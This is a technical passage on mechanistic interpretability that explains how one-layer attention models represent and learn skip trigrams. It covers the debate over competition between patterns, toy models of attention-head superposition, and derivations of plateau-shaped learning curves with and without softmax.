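In the string "ACQ", head 2 attends to A and writes nothing. Head 1 gives A and Q almost no weight, so it attends to C and writes T. In "BCQ", head 1 attends to B, while head 2 attends to C and writes F. The letter C therefore leads to opposite answers depending on the letter before it, although no entry in either head's tables has changed. The other two strings work the same way with D.

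Shlegeris used scores of ±100,000, but much smaller ones are enough. With scores of ±3, head 1 gives C about 91% of its attention when A comes first and about 5% when B comes first.

The solution requires softmax normalisation. With linear attention, C would add its score times its OV entry whichever letter came first. Every head's contribution would then be a sum of separate effects, and the proof above would rule out a solution with any number of heads. A single softmax head also fails, because its output is a sum of separate terms divided by a positive total, and dividing by a positive number cannot change which answer scores highest. The proof does not apply to two softmax heads because their outputs are divided by different totals.

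Shlegeris thought gradient descent would probably find this solution easily, but the argument concerns only what a model can represent. The argument also extends beyond skip trigrams. For patterns of any fixed length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can represent some functions that no set of those patterns can.

### Does competition change the description or only complicate it?

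Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote that attention to one source token depends on all the others, but still wrote of their one-layer models, "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery." Shlegeris objected that one cannot understand an attention score without knowing which other tokens are likely to appear. Suppose a head links related nouns in news articles, and these links would be unhelpful in computer code. The head could suppress them in code by attending strongly to programming keywords and writing nothing when it does so. Someone who searched the head's tables for large skip trigrams would find the links between nouns but miss that keywords suppress them.

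Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied that this behaviour is competition between skip trigrams, and compared it to proteins in a cell. One protein tends to bind to another with a certain strength, but a third protein that binds more strongly can block it. The table of binding strengths is still correct, but to predict what happens, one must also know which proteins are present. Olah conceded not having realised that competition could produce behaviour like the four-string example.

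Neel Nanda, another of the paper's authors, agreed that one-layer models do more than apply skip trigrams and suggested other things they probably do. A head could favour nearby sources, so that "keep" affects "in" only at short range. One skip trigram could take priority over another. A head could also respond to the general type of text, for instance by making words common in code more likely whenever the text contains enough programming keywords.

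Nanda also pointed out that a skip trigram doesn't specify what happens when A occurs several times. Suppose that only A and a marker at the start of the text receive more than negligible attention. If A has an attention score of 10 and the marker has 0, one occurrence of A already takes nearly all the attention, and more occurrences add almost nothing. If A has a score of 0 and the marker has 5, one occurrence receives 0.7% of the attention, two receive 1.3% and ten receive 6.3%, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the count. The effect of the same skip trigram can therefore depend either on whether A occurs or on how often it does.

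Shlegeris proved that a set of skip trigrams with fixed strengths is strictly less expressive than softmax attention. Olah's reply is also right about the weights, because in a model without position information or layer normalisation, the QK and OV tables, the direct path and the softmax rule determine every prediction exactly. However, one can't read each pair of table entries as a separate effect on the output.

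They also differed over how much an explanation should rely on typical data. Knowing which tokens usually occur together can greatly simplify an explanation, because many possible conflicts between skip trigrams never arise. Olah worried that such an explanation might fail on unusual inputs, which matter most for safety. Neither could say how much competition matters in ordinary text. Shlegeris reported only that an informal investigation had found the skip-trigram description of language models somewhat accurate but not excellent.

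### More patterns than heads

The rank limit suggests that a model with more conflicting skip trigrams than heads must make errors or spread patterns across heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) presented a toy model of the second possibility. Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan proposed that attention heads could hold overlapping circuits. They borrowed the term "superposition" from work on neurons, where it means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap.

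In one experiment, researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip trigrams occurred more often than chance. The conflicting skip trigrams all shared a source token but had different destination and output tokens, like "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The researchers called them OV-incoherent because the OV matrix receives only the source token and has no information about which destination is attending to it. When there were more of these skip trigrams than heads, each one involved at least two heads. The researchers concluded that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

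They did not yet know what algorithm the model used. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can handle many of these patterns with zero loss. One head always attends to the current token and predicts as if the shared source token had occurred. If the shared source token is present, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. If it is absent, the other head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's prediction.

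The original example used numbered tokens, but the method works equally well for the two phrases with "keep":

| Text | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | mind +4 | attends to "keep", adds nothing | mind +4 |
| keep … at | bay +4 | attends to "keep", adds nothing | bay +4 |
| walk … in | mind +4 | attends to "in", mind −4 | 0 |
| walk … at | bay +4 | attends to "at", bay −4 | 0 |

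Some researchers describe the pair as a copying head and a negative copying head. "Copying" is a loose term here, since the predicting head maps "in" to "mind" rather than repeating "in".

This solution gets around the rank limit because the OV entries of "keep" are zero in both heads, so "keep" has no direct effect on the output. The information about "mind" and "bay" is in the OV entries of "in" and "at", and "keep" acts only by drawing attention away from them. A search for large skip trigrams that start with "keep" would find nothing, even though the model correctly predicts every skip trigram that starts with "keep".

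In a model with a trainable direct path, even the predicting head is unnecessary. Let the direct path hold any table $g(B,C)$, and let one head write $-g(B,C)$ when it attends to the current token and nothing when it attends to A. If $a$ is the attention weight on A and the current token receives the rest, the logits are

$$g(B,C) - (1-a)\,g(B,C) = a\,g(B,C)$$

The table $g$ can have a much higher rank than one. The size of the head's OV matrix limits this rank, because the matrix has to hold the same table with the opposite sign. This fits with *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), which finds that the capacity of one-layer attention-only models depends more on the dimension of the value and output matrices than on that of the query and key matrices.

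In the trained models, however, each head handled a subset of the skip trigrams, so neither was purely a predicting head or a cancelling head. Even so, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right name for the example. Opposing heads also occur in other tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes softmax heads that form positive and negative pairs when they learn to fit a linear function to examples in the prompt.

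Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a later toy model of superposition that had to compress five known attention heads into two. The researchers generated the five heads' attention patterns at random and gave them to the model, which learned only how to mix them. When most entries of the five heads' OV matrices were zero, the heads formed a geometric pattern much like the one that overlapping features form in toy models of neurons. This is a cleaner example of superposition because the number of true heads is known. But the model could only mix the given patterns linearly, so it could not use competition between tokens the way the earlier two-head solution does.

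Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe studied patterns with a fixed destination token, which they called OV-coherent. In their task, two of the numbers 1 to 4 appear among irrelevant tokens, followed by a 0, and the model must name the pair. There are ten possible answers, including pairs such as 3 and 3. A trained model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Each head ranked the four numbers and attended to the highest-ranked one present, and the two rankings were in opposite orders:

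| Head | Ranking | When the text contains 3 and 4 | Pairs it then supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | attends to 3, so 2 must be absent | 1 and 3, 3 and 3, 3 and 4 |
| Head 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | attends to 4, so 1 must be absent | 2 and 4, 3 and 4, 4 and 4 |

Only "3 and 4" receives support from both heads. A head attends to its second choice only when its first choice does not occur in the text, so attention to the second choice carries information about the whole text.

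The task does not require any of this. A single head with at least four dimensions can attend equally to both numbers and let each one raise the logit of every pair that contains it, with a slightly larger boost for the doubled pair. These are ordinary skip trigrams, and their sum gives the right answer. Greenspan and Wynroe knew of this solution, and one of them later agreed that the example was not superposition in the strict sense. The example is still useful evidence in the dispute about competition, because gradient descent produced competition in a task that skip trigrams alone could have solved, whereas Shlegeris built a model by hand for a task that requires competition.

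### Counting circuits before finding them

Anthropic originally interpreted each skip trigram as a circuit. The data contained more conflicting skip trigrams than the model had heads, so some circuits would have had to share heads. In the later explanation, there are only two circuits: one predicts as if the source token were present, and the other cancels that prediction unless the token is present. The model has two heads, so these circuits don't have to overlap. The researchers built the data from skip trigrams, but the model would not necessarily build its solution from them.

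An experiment could distinguish these descriptions by holding the model's attention weights fixed and deleting everything the heads copy from "keep". If the model stores "keep in mind" as a skip trigram, the boost to "mind" should disappear. In the two-head solution, nothing would change, because the heads copy nothing from "keep".

Finding skip trigrams with a method designed to look for them does not establish that the skip-trigram description is correct. *Gated Attention Blocks* trains a modified attention block to imitate an original one, under a penalty that favours sparse attention, and gives each OV-incoherent skip trigram its own head. The result is easier to read, but the penalty encourages this division, and a block can match the original's outputs while computing them differently.

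The choice of unit also affects what researchers should measure during training. Suppose they track the QK entry that links "in" to "keep" and the OV entry that links "keep" to "mind". In the two-head solution, the product of those entries would stay at zero while the model learned the phrase perfectly. This can't happen in a one-layer model with linear attention, because there a source token can influence the output only through its own OV entries.

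There is evidence that attention heads in larger models perform some computations jointly. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) finds that about 25% of the attention units it extracts are spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues decomposed attention in an 18-layer transformer into 100,000 learned features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition.

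In the same study, Jermyn and colleagues looked for skip trigrams as a distinct kind of unit. A skip trigram needs to move only one dimension of information, while general copying needs many, so they expected that grouping features by their attention patterns might give many small groups for skip trigrams and a few large ones for copying. They found a smooth range of group sizes, with no separate population corresponding to skip trigrams.

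## How does one skip trigram form without softmax?

With linear attention, a single skip trigram forms along an S-shaped curve. The prediction hardly changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off. We can calculate the whole curve because we only have to track two numbers, the QK entry that links B to A and the OV entry that links A to C.

### Two equations for two entries

Take "soup … the, then spoon". Let $q$ be the QK entry that links "the" to "soup", and let $v$ be the OV entry that links "soup" to "spoon". After "soup … the", the head adds

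$$w = qv$$

to the logit of "spoon". Suppose that the best value for $w$ is $s$ (which now stands for the target, not for a QK entry as it did earlier), and that the pattern occurs in a fraction $p$ of the training examples. If we ignore all other tokens and use the squared error, the loss is

$$L = \frac{p}{2}\,(s-qv)^2$$

Under gradient flow, the two entries change at these rates:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = p\,v\,(s-qv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = p\,q\,(s-qv)$$

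Each rate has the remaining error, $s-qv$, and the other entry as factors, so both gradients are small while both entries are small. Once one entry grows, the other grows faster, which speeds up the first.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the same pair of equations for deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear between them. In these networks, the two numbers are the strengths of the connections into and out of a hidden layer. The derivation doesn't involve attention, so the S-shaped curve comes from training a product of two numbers.

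### Leaving the saddle

Small starting values put the model near the saddle at $q=v=0$. The error there is still about $s$, so the rates are roughly $psv$ and $psq$. Adding and subtracting them gives

$$\frac{d(q+v)}{dt} \approx ps\,(q+v), \qquad \frac{d(q-v)}{dt} \approx -ps\,(q-v)$$

The sum $q+v$ grows exponentially and the difference $q-v$ shrinks exponentially. Training therefore leaves the saddle along the line $q=v$, and takes longer to do so when the starting values are smaller. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) traces this explanation of plateaus to work by Fukumizu and Amari in 2000.

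If the sum starts negative, both entries become negative. The head gives "soup" a negative score and writes the opposite of "spoon", so the two minus signs cancel. Someone who looked only for large positive entries would miss this solution. If $q$ and $v$ are exactly opposite at the start, training converges to the saddle, but a random start has essentially no chance of this.

### A quantity that training cannot change

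Multiply the first equation by $q$ and the second by $v$. The right-hand sides are now the same, so

$$q\frac{dq}{dt} = v\frac{dv}{dt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d}{dt}\left(q^2-v^2\right)=0$$

The difference between the squares keeps its starting value throughout training. If $q^2$ rises by 0.5, then $v^2$ must also rise by 0.5. So when both entries start close to zero, neither half of the circuit forms first. (With softmax, the OV entry can get ahead.)

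Saxe and colleagues derived this from a symmetry. Doubling $q$ and halving $v$ leaves the prediction unchanged, and Noether's theorem, a result from physics, links continuous symmetries like this one to conserved quantities. Conservation is exact only under gradient flow. With gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the difference by $1-(\eta p\,(s-qv))^2$. For $\eta=0.1$ and $p=s=1$, the difference shrinks by about 1% per step early in training and by almost nothing later, when the error is small.

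### The curve and its timing

The product changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = p\,(q^2+v^2)(s-w)$$

If the two entries start out equal, they stay equal, so $q^2+v^2=2w$ and

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2p\,w\,(s-w)$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs short of food. If $w$ starts at $w_0$, the solution is

$$w(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{w_0}-1\right)e^{-2pst}}$$

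The prediction reaches half its target when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\left(s/w_0-1\right)}{2ps}$$

Here are some times for a target of $s=1$:

| Starting value of $q$ and $v$ | $w_0$ | Frequency $p$ | Time to 10% of target | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
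| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 12 | 23 | 34 |

Dividing these times by the learning rate converts them to steps of gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.01, a time of 2.3 is about 230 steps.

Making the starting product a hundred times smaller doubles the half-time, because the delay depends on the logarithm of that product. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units of time, so it looks more sudden after the longer plateau. Much of the early progress is hard to see in the loss, which has fallen by only about 19% when $w$ reaches a tenth of its target.

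A pattern that is one tenth as frequent takes exactly ten times as long. Weaker patterns also take longer, and if $s$ is 0.1 instead of 1, the half-time in the second row rises from 4.6 to about 35.

If we treat a bigram as a single entry $\theta$ in the direct path, its equation is $d\theta/dt = p(s-\theta)$, which, unlike the skip trigram's, has no second factor. Starting from zero, $\theta$ changes fastest at the beginning and reaches half its target $s$ at time $0.69/p$, however large the target is. In this model, bigrams are therefore learned faster at first than equally frequent skip trigrams when both start training together.

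### Starting with one half in place

The plateau depends on both entries starting small. Suppose $v$ starts at 1 and $q$ at 0, so the head would write "spoon" if it attended to "soup", but it does not yet do so. For $s=p=1$, the prediction rises fastest at the start and reaches half its target at about time 0.6, sooner than the bigram does. The S-shape disappears once $|q^2-v^2|$ exceeds about $0.71s$.

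The conserved quantity also determines where this run ends. Any pair with $qv=1$ gives the right prediction, but the only positive pair that also has $v^2-q^2=1$ is $q\approx0.79$ and $v\approx1.27$. A run that starts with $q$ and $v$ equal ends at $q=v=1$, so the two models make identical predictions with different weights.

In *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the term "dynamical feedback principle" for the way two factors speed up each other's learning. They describe how a large imbalance between layers removes this effect. The larger factor hardly changes, so the smaller one learns almost as if it were the only trained parameter. Whether a skip trigram forms suddenly therefore depends partly on the initial weights.

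### Does frequency decide the order?

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, tested the effect of task frequency using five artificial tasks. Each input contained 32 bits and a label for one of the tasks. The network had to report whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even, and each task used a different three. The frequency of the $k$-th task was proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

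They modelled each task as a product of two numbers, which gives the same logistic curve with the task's frequency in the exponent. A real network must also learn which bits matter, so they fitted one constant to a network trained on a single task. This slowed the predicted curve by a factor of 22. The adjusted formula then predicted when each of the five tasks would emerge in a two-layer network without attention.

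A transformer also learned the tasks in the predicted order and with the predicted spacing. With $\alpha=0.9$, the fifth task appeared about 1/21 as often as the first, so the formula predicts a delay about 21 times as long. The measured times, averaged over five runs, followed this power law. But the two-layer networks took longer than predicted to finish learning each task. Nam and colleagues attribute this to several neurons sharing a task, because each neuron follows its own S-shaped curve and some are much slower than others.

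Each input in this experiment belongs to only one task, whereas skip trigrams in ordinary text can overlap. The calculation still shows that the total loss can fall smoothly even when each pattern forms abruptly. With a great many tasks whose frequencies follow this power law, the total loss falls roughly as training time to the power $-\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

### From two numbers to two vectors

In 2022, Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris proposed that tasks with several interdependent components cause at least some of the sudden drops in loss during training. They also asked whether anyone knew of S-shaped loss curves with a different cause.

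Their simplest example replaces the two numbers with two vectors. The target is a table with entries $a_i b_j$, which has rank one, and the model must learn vectors $x$ and $y$ whose products $x_i y_j$ match it. With squared loss, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (b\cdot y)\,a - |y|^2 x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (a\cdot x)\,b - |x|^2 y$$

The first term in each equation moves a vector towards its target, at a speed that depends on how well the other vector matches its own target. The second term shrinks the vector. In many dimensions, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so $b\cdot y$ and $a\cdot x$ are small at the start and the second term dominates.

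The loss then goes through four stages. It falls while the random starting values decay, stays nearly flat while the correct components are still small, drops quickly as they reinforce each other, and levels off. Jermyn and Shlegeris saw this sequence in their numerical runs. Once the wrong components are gone, the equations reduce to those for $q$ and $v$, with $p=1$ and $s=|a||b|$. The two-number model has no initial fall in the loss because it has no wrong components to remove.

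They also tried targets of higher rank, using 100-dimensional vectors. A target of rank 10 gave a similar curve with a longer plateau. At rank 100, the highest possible, there was no plateau. The loss fell exponentially at first and then followed a power law. They attributed this to the hundred random vectors already spanning the same space as the target, so that every part of the target provides a useful gradient from the start.

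By that reasoning, plateaus should get shorter as the rank rises, but the plateau at rank 10 was longer. The ten parts may have finished at different times, which Jermyn and Shlegeris noted spreads out the drop. Finally, they imitated a whole attention head with four low-rank matrices and no softmax, and again found a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

They ended by asking whether a low-rank task with several components could avoid an S-curve. The unequal start above is an example, because its curve has no slow beginning even though the task still needs both $q$ and $v$.

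### Weight decay and Adam

Language models are not usually trained by plain gradient descent on a squared error. Neel Nanda asked how the account would change with other optimizers and losses, and Jermyn and Lawrence Chan ran some quick experiments. With cross-entropy, the loss language models use, rank-2 targets produced two plateaus.

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at a rate $\lambda$ times its size. Jermyn expected it to speed up the initial decay and to leave the final solution slightly off target, but to change nothing else. Chan's runs showed that it extended the initial exponential phase. In the model with two numbers, weight decay has a further effect. For equal entries, the equation becomes

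$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w\,\big(p(s-w)-\lambda\big)$$

If $ps$ is larger than $\lambda$, the product settles at $s-\lambda/p$. If $ps$ is smaller, the product shrinks to zero and the model never learns the pattern. With $s=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the model never learns a skip trigram that occurs in fewer than 1% of examples. A single bigram entry has no such threshold. It settles at $ps/(p+\lambda)$, which is half its target when $p=\lambda$.

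Adam, a very common optimizer, rescales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradient. This matters because tiny gradients cause the plateau. In an idealised version where every weight moves at a constant speed in the direction that lowers the loss, $q$ and $v$ grow linearly with time and $w$ grows quadratically. Reducing the starting product from 0.01 to 0.0001 lengthens the half-time by only about 15%, whereas the same reduction doubles it under gradient flow.

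In Chan's experiments, AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, seemed only to speed up learning at rank 1. With Adam, Jermyn found much the same stages as before at ranks 2 and 10, but at rank 100 the plateau came back in every example he tried. He described these as a few attempts, not a quantitative study. The half-time formula is therefore a poor guide to how long a plateau lasts under Adam, even where the loss curve has a similar shape.

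### An exact solution for a linear transformer

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, found the same equations in a one-layer transformer trained on a more demanding task. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs of vectors, $x$ and $y$, related by $y=Wx$, followed by a new $x$ for which the model must predict the matching $y$. $W$ differs between tasks, so the model cannot store it in its weights and has to infer it from the prompt.

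The input vectors vary more in some directions than in others. Their covariance matrix records this variation, and its eigenvectors are directions in which the inputs vary independently. Mainali and Teixeira showed that each direction has its own pair of weights, one from the merged query-key matrix and one from the merged output matrix. If we call them $q_\alpha$ and $v_\alpha$, and call the variance in that direction $\sigma_\alpha$, the equations are

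$$\frac{dq_\alpha}{dt} = k\sigma_\alpha^2\,v_\alpha\left(1-\frac{q_\alpha v_\alpha}{w^*_\alpha}\right), \qquad \frac{dv_\alpha}{dt} = k\sigma_\alpha^2\,q_\alpha\left(1-\frac{q_\alpha v_\alpha}{w^*_\alpha}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the learning rate times the number of tasks, and $w^*_\alpha$ is the product's final value. These are the skip-trigram equations with $k\sigma_\alpha^2$ in place of $ps$. The difference $q_\alpha^2-v_\alpha^2$ again stays constant, and equal starting values again give a logistic curve. The model learns a direction with twice the variance in about a quarter of the time. It learns the directions one after another, and the loss plateaus whenever one direction has been learned and the next has barely begun. In simulations, the weights and the loss closely followed the formulas.

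"Linear" can be misleading here, because the equations for the weights contain products of three weights, such as $q_\alpha v_\alpha^2$. These products are enough to produce plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. The loss never reaches zero, because a short prompt gives only a rough estimate of how the inputs vary. With one-dimensional inputs and ten examples per prompt, a sixth of the starting loss remains.

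Mainali and Teixeira also looked for signs of staged learning in softmax attention-only models with one to four layers. They measured effective rank, which indicates how many directions a matrix uses substantially. In models with at least two layers, it dipped around the time the models began to learn from their prompts, most clearly in the QK matrices. In the one-layer model, the effective rank of the OV matrices rose steadily. This is weak evidence for the theory, since other processes could cause such dips, and the one-layer model, which is closest to the skip-trigram case, did not show them.

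### What the two solutions assume

| Aspect | One skip trigram | Mainali and Teixeira's model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | One linear head | One linear head, with no position information |
| Weights | Merged QK and OV entries | Merged QK and OV matrices |
| Loss | Squared error | Squared error |
| Data | No other tokens or patterns have any effect | Inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and every $W$ stretches them along the directions in which they vary |
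| Prompt | Length has no effect | $N$ is large enough to neglect the new $x$ when estimating the covariance |
| Starting weights | Small, positive and equal | Small, equal and aligned with the same directions, with two other blocks of weights at zero |
| Training | Gradient flow on the exact loss | Steps small enough to resemble gradient flow, averaged over tasks and examples |

Using squared error rather than cross-entropy mostly affects the end of the curve. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy and the model chooses between "spoon" and one alternative, with "spoon" always right. The error term $s-qv$ then becomes $1/(1+e^{w})$. This is close to one half near the saddle, so growth still starts slowly and exponentially. But the error term never reaches zero, so $w$ keeps growing, more and more slowly, instead of settling at a target.

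Ignoring other patterns is a larger simplification because patterns can share entries. For example, "soup … the, then spoon" and "soup … the, then bowl" use the same QK entry. The conserved quantity is then $q^2-v_1^2-v_2^2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the OV entries for the two outputs. If the two patterns have the same target and their OV entries start out equal, they form together, about as fast as a single pattern with a target 1.4 times as large. Patterns that share an entry but require different values for it would slow each other down.

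Mainali and Teixeira rely most on the assumption that every task uses the same directions as the data. Without it, the equations for different pairs of weights would depend on each other. The analysis also assumes that the inputs in each prompt vary along exactly those directions, which is only approximately true of a finite sample. The zero blocks are a milder assumption, because in simulations that started these blocks at small nonzero values, training drove them towards zero.

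*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* argues that researchers should find out how much the product structure alone explains before turning to nonlinearity, though it accepts that some phenomena may need nonlinearity. Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network followed their curves fairly well on one task, but warned that this probably depended on the task. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* argues that when a model has several heads, simplifications that separate their equations can hide how the heads affect one another during training.

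## What changes when softmax is put back?

Softmax lets the OV entry grow first, so a model with all its weights at zero no longer starts at a saddle. The plateau remains, but its duration is now proportional to the length of the text, because the right token at first receives only an equal share of the attention.

### One pattern among T positions

Suppose a text has $T$ positions, one of which holds the source token that matters. Each position carries a number that stands for what the head would copy from there. The numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model should output $s$ times the number at the source token's position, so the other $T-1$ positions only add noise.

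Let $q$ be the amount by which the right token's score exceeds the score of each filler token, and let $v$ be the OV entry. Softmax gives the right token an attention weight of

$$a = \frac{e^q}{e^q + T - 1}$$

and gives each filler token $(1-a)/(T-1)$. The head multiplies the weighted average of the numbers by $v$. When we square the error and average over texts, the cross terms vanish because the numbers are independent, which leaves

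$$L = \frac12\left[(s-av)^2 + \frac{v^2(1-a)^2}{T-1}\right]$$

The first term is the error on the right token and the second is the noise from the filler. Since $da/dq = a(1-a)$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = -a(s-av) + \frac{(1-a)^2\,v}{T-1}$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = -a(1-a)\,v\left[(s-av) + \frac{(1-a)\,v}{T-1}\right]$$

Now set $q=v=0$. The gradient for $q$ is zero, as it was without softmax, but attention starts at $1/T$ instead of zero, so the gradient for $v$ is $-s/T$. The OV entry therefore moves first. In fact this loss has no saddle anywhere. For any $q$, the best choice of $v$ gives a loss of

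$$\frac{s^2/2}{1+e^{2q}/(T-1)}$$

which keeps falling as $q$ rises, so there is always a direction that helps.

Softmax also removes two other features of the linear solution. Attention weights are now positive, so $v$ must have the same sign as $s$, and the mirror-image solution with two negative entries no longer works. The difference $q^2-v^2$ is no longer constant, because doubling $q$ and halving $v$ now changes the prediction.

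Starting with uniform attention removes the saddle, and functions other than softmax can also provide that start. Duranthon and colleagues proved for their single-location task that purely linear attention has no useful gradient at the start, while any attention function with a nonzero average does. Adding 1 to every linear score is enough, as they did in their own linear model.

### Why the plateau remains

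Suppose for a moment that attention stayed uniform. With $a=1/T$, the equation for $v$ simplifies to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{s-v}{T}$$

so $v$ settles at $s$. The loss is then $\frac12 s^2(1-1/T)$, a fraction $1/T$ below where it started. For $T=64$ and $s=1$, it has gone from 0.500 to about 0.492. The OV entry has learned all it can from uniform attention, and the loss curve hardly shows it.

In a full run, attention starts to move before $v$ has settled. Solving the two equations numerically for $T=64$ and $s=1$ gives:

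| Time | Attention on the right token | $v$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 2.5% | 0.77 | 0.485 |
| 96 | 11% | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| 102 | 27% | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 2,700 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.0001 |

The OV entry overshoots its target because a larger $v$ can make up for weak attention, then falls back as attention rises. If $v$ had time to reach its best value at every stage, 11% attention would be enough to halve the loss. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in a classification task, where training the output and value weights brought the loss almost to zero with only a fifth of the attention on the informative tokens.

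While attention is low, $T$ enters the equations only as a factor of $1/T$ in the speed, so a longer text produces the same curve, stretched out in time. For $s=1$, attention takes off at a time of about $1.5\,T$, so doubling the length of the text doubles the length of the plateau. In the linear model, by contrast, the length of the plateau depends on how small the starting weights are, and the filler has no effect.

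A pattern that is a tenth as frequent still takes ten times as long, but strength matters more than it did without softmax. When $s$ is small, $v$ settles near $s$ well before attention changes much, and the plateau lasts about $T/(2s^2)$. Reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.1 lengthens the plateau from about $1.5\,T$ to about $50\,T$, a factor of 33. The same reduction made the linear half-time less than eight times as long.

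Training also finishes slowly. The factor $a(1-a)$ in the gradient for $q$ shrinks as attention approaches 1, and the loss eventually falls as $1/(4t)$, whereas the linear model's error shrinks exponentially. In the run above, attention would not reach 99% until a time of about 310,000. By then the loss would have almost no room left to fall, so a trained head that gives its target 90% of its attention may have stopped receiving a noticeable gradient.

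### Which half holds training back?

Without softmax, starting with either half of the circuit in place removes the plateau, but with softmax only the QK half does. If attention is fully on the right token from the start, $v$ follows $dv/dt = s-v$ and the loss falls immediately. If we instead hold $v$ at its final value of 1, attention to the right token still takes a time of about $T$ to start rising quickly, because the gradient for $q$ is proportional to the attention the token already receives.

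Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) had already traced a delay in learning to the softmax in attention. In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, they studied tasks with an intermediate step that the model must learn on its own. The loss stayed flat for hundreds of passes through the data and then dropped abruptly. Their modifications shortened the delay.

But softmax cannot be the only cause, since linear attention has plateaus too. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, used linear attention to rule out vanishing softmax gradients. Their model had one layer, one head and an MLP. It received 16 numbers and had to output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. It quickly learned the first output, which was a copy of the first input. The loss then barely fell between steps 50 and 150, even though a growing share of the attention was going to the right positions.

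They then multiplied the attention on the right positions during training. Multiplying it by ten made the model converge sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made it converge much later. When they fixed the embeddings and the query and key weights at their final values and retrained the later layers, the plateau disappeared. Fixing the MLP or the embeddings at their final values did not remove it. This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but less direct evidence about the two halves of a head, since the MLP is not the OV matrix.

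### Text length, data diversity and repetition

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed almost the same model as above. Each token in their task is a vector of $d$ random numbers, and the correct answer is a fixed matrix times the last token. The model must learn both the matrix and where to attend. To keep the mathematics manageable, they gave each position its own trainable score, so attention did not depend on what the tokens were.

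If the attention scores start equal and the matrix starts at zero, their loss reduces to the one above with $s=1$, except that $v$ learns $d$ times more slowly. This is because the model has to learn the matrix in $d$ directions, and each input carries only a little information about each direction. The dimension $d$ therefore measures how diverse the data are. Even when $v$ learns much more slowly than $q$, it has to change first, because $q$ has no gradient until $v$ changes.

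Near the start, $v$ grows at about $1/(dT)$ and $q$ at about $v/T$. Each one's growth depends on the other, so the pair grows at the geometric mean of $1/(dT)$ and $1/T$, which is $1/(\sqrt d\,T)$. The plateau should therefore lengthen as $\sqrt d\,T$. In simulations of the simplified model, Zucchet and colleagues measured $T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, very close to this prediction.

Their formula for the length of the plateau also contains a logarithm. By replacing the equations with linear ones near the start, they estimated that the loss falls by a fraction $\varepsilon$ after a time of

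$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

The logarithm comes from the approximation, which ignores that rising attention speeds up its own growth. We can keep this effect and neglect the filler noise, which matters little when $d$ is large. With time measured in units of $\sqrt d\,T$, the quantity $u=e^{-q}$ then satisfies $u''=-1/u$ and reaches zero at $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. For $T=512$ and $d=64$, attention should take off at about 5,100. The power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations gives 5,600 for an 80% fall in the loss, while the formula with the logarithm gives about 17,000. The formula therefore has the right scaling but overestimates the delay about threefold.

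One of the two ways that repeating data shortens the plateau is through repetition within a text. If the relevant token occurs $B$ times, it starts with $B$ times as much attention, and the plateau is $B$ times shorter. Zucchet and colleagues found almost exactly this relationship in the simplified model.

The other kind of repetition is across texts. Suppose that in a fraction $r$ of the examples the relevant token is always the same one. The model learns the right output for that token first, which gives attention a reason to move to the right position, and the better attention then helps it learn the outputs for all the other tokens. The predicted plateau is shorter by a factor of

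$$\sqrt{r^2d+(1-r)^2}$$

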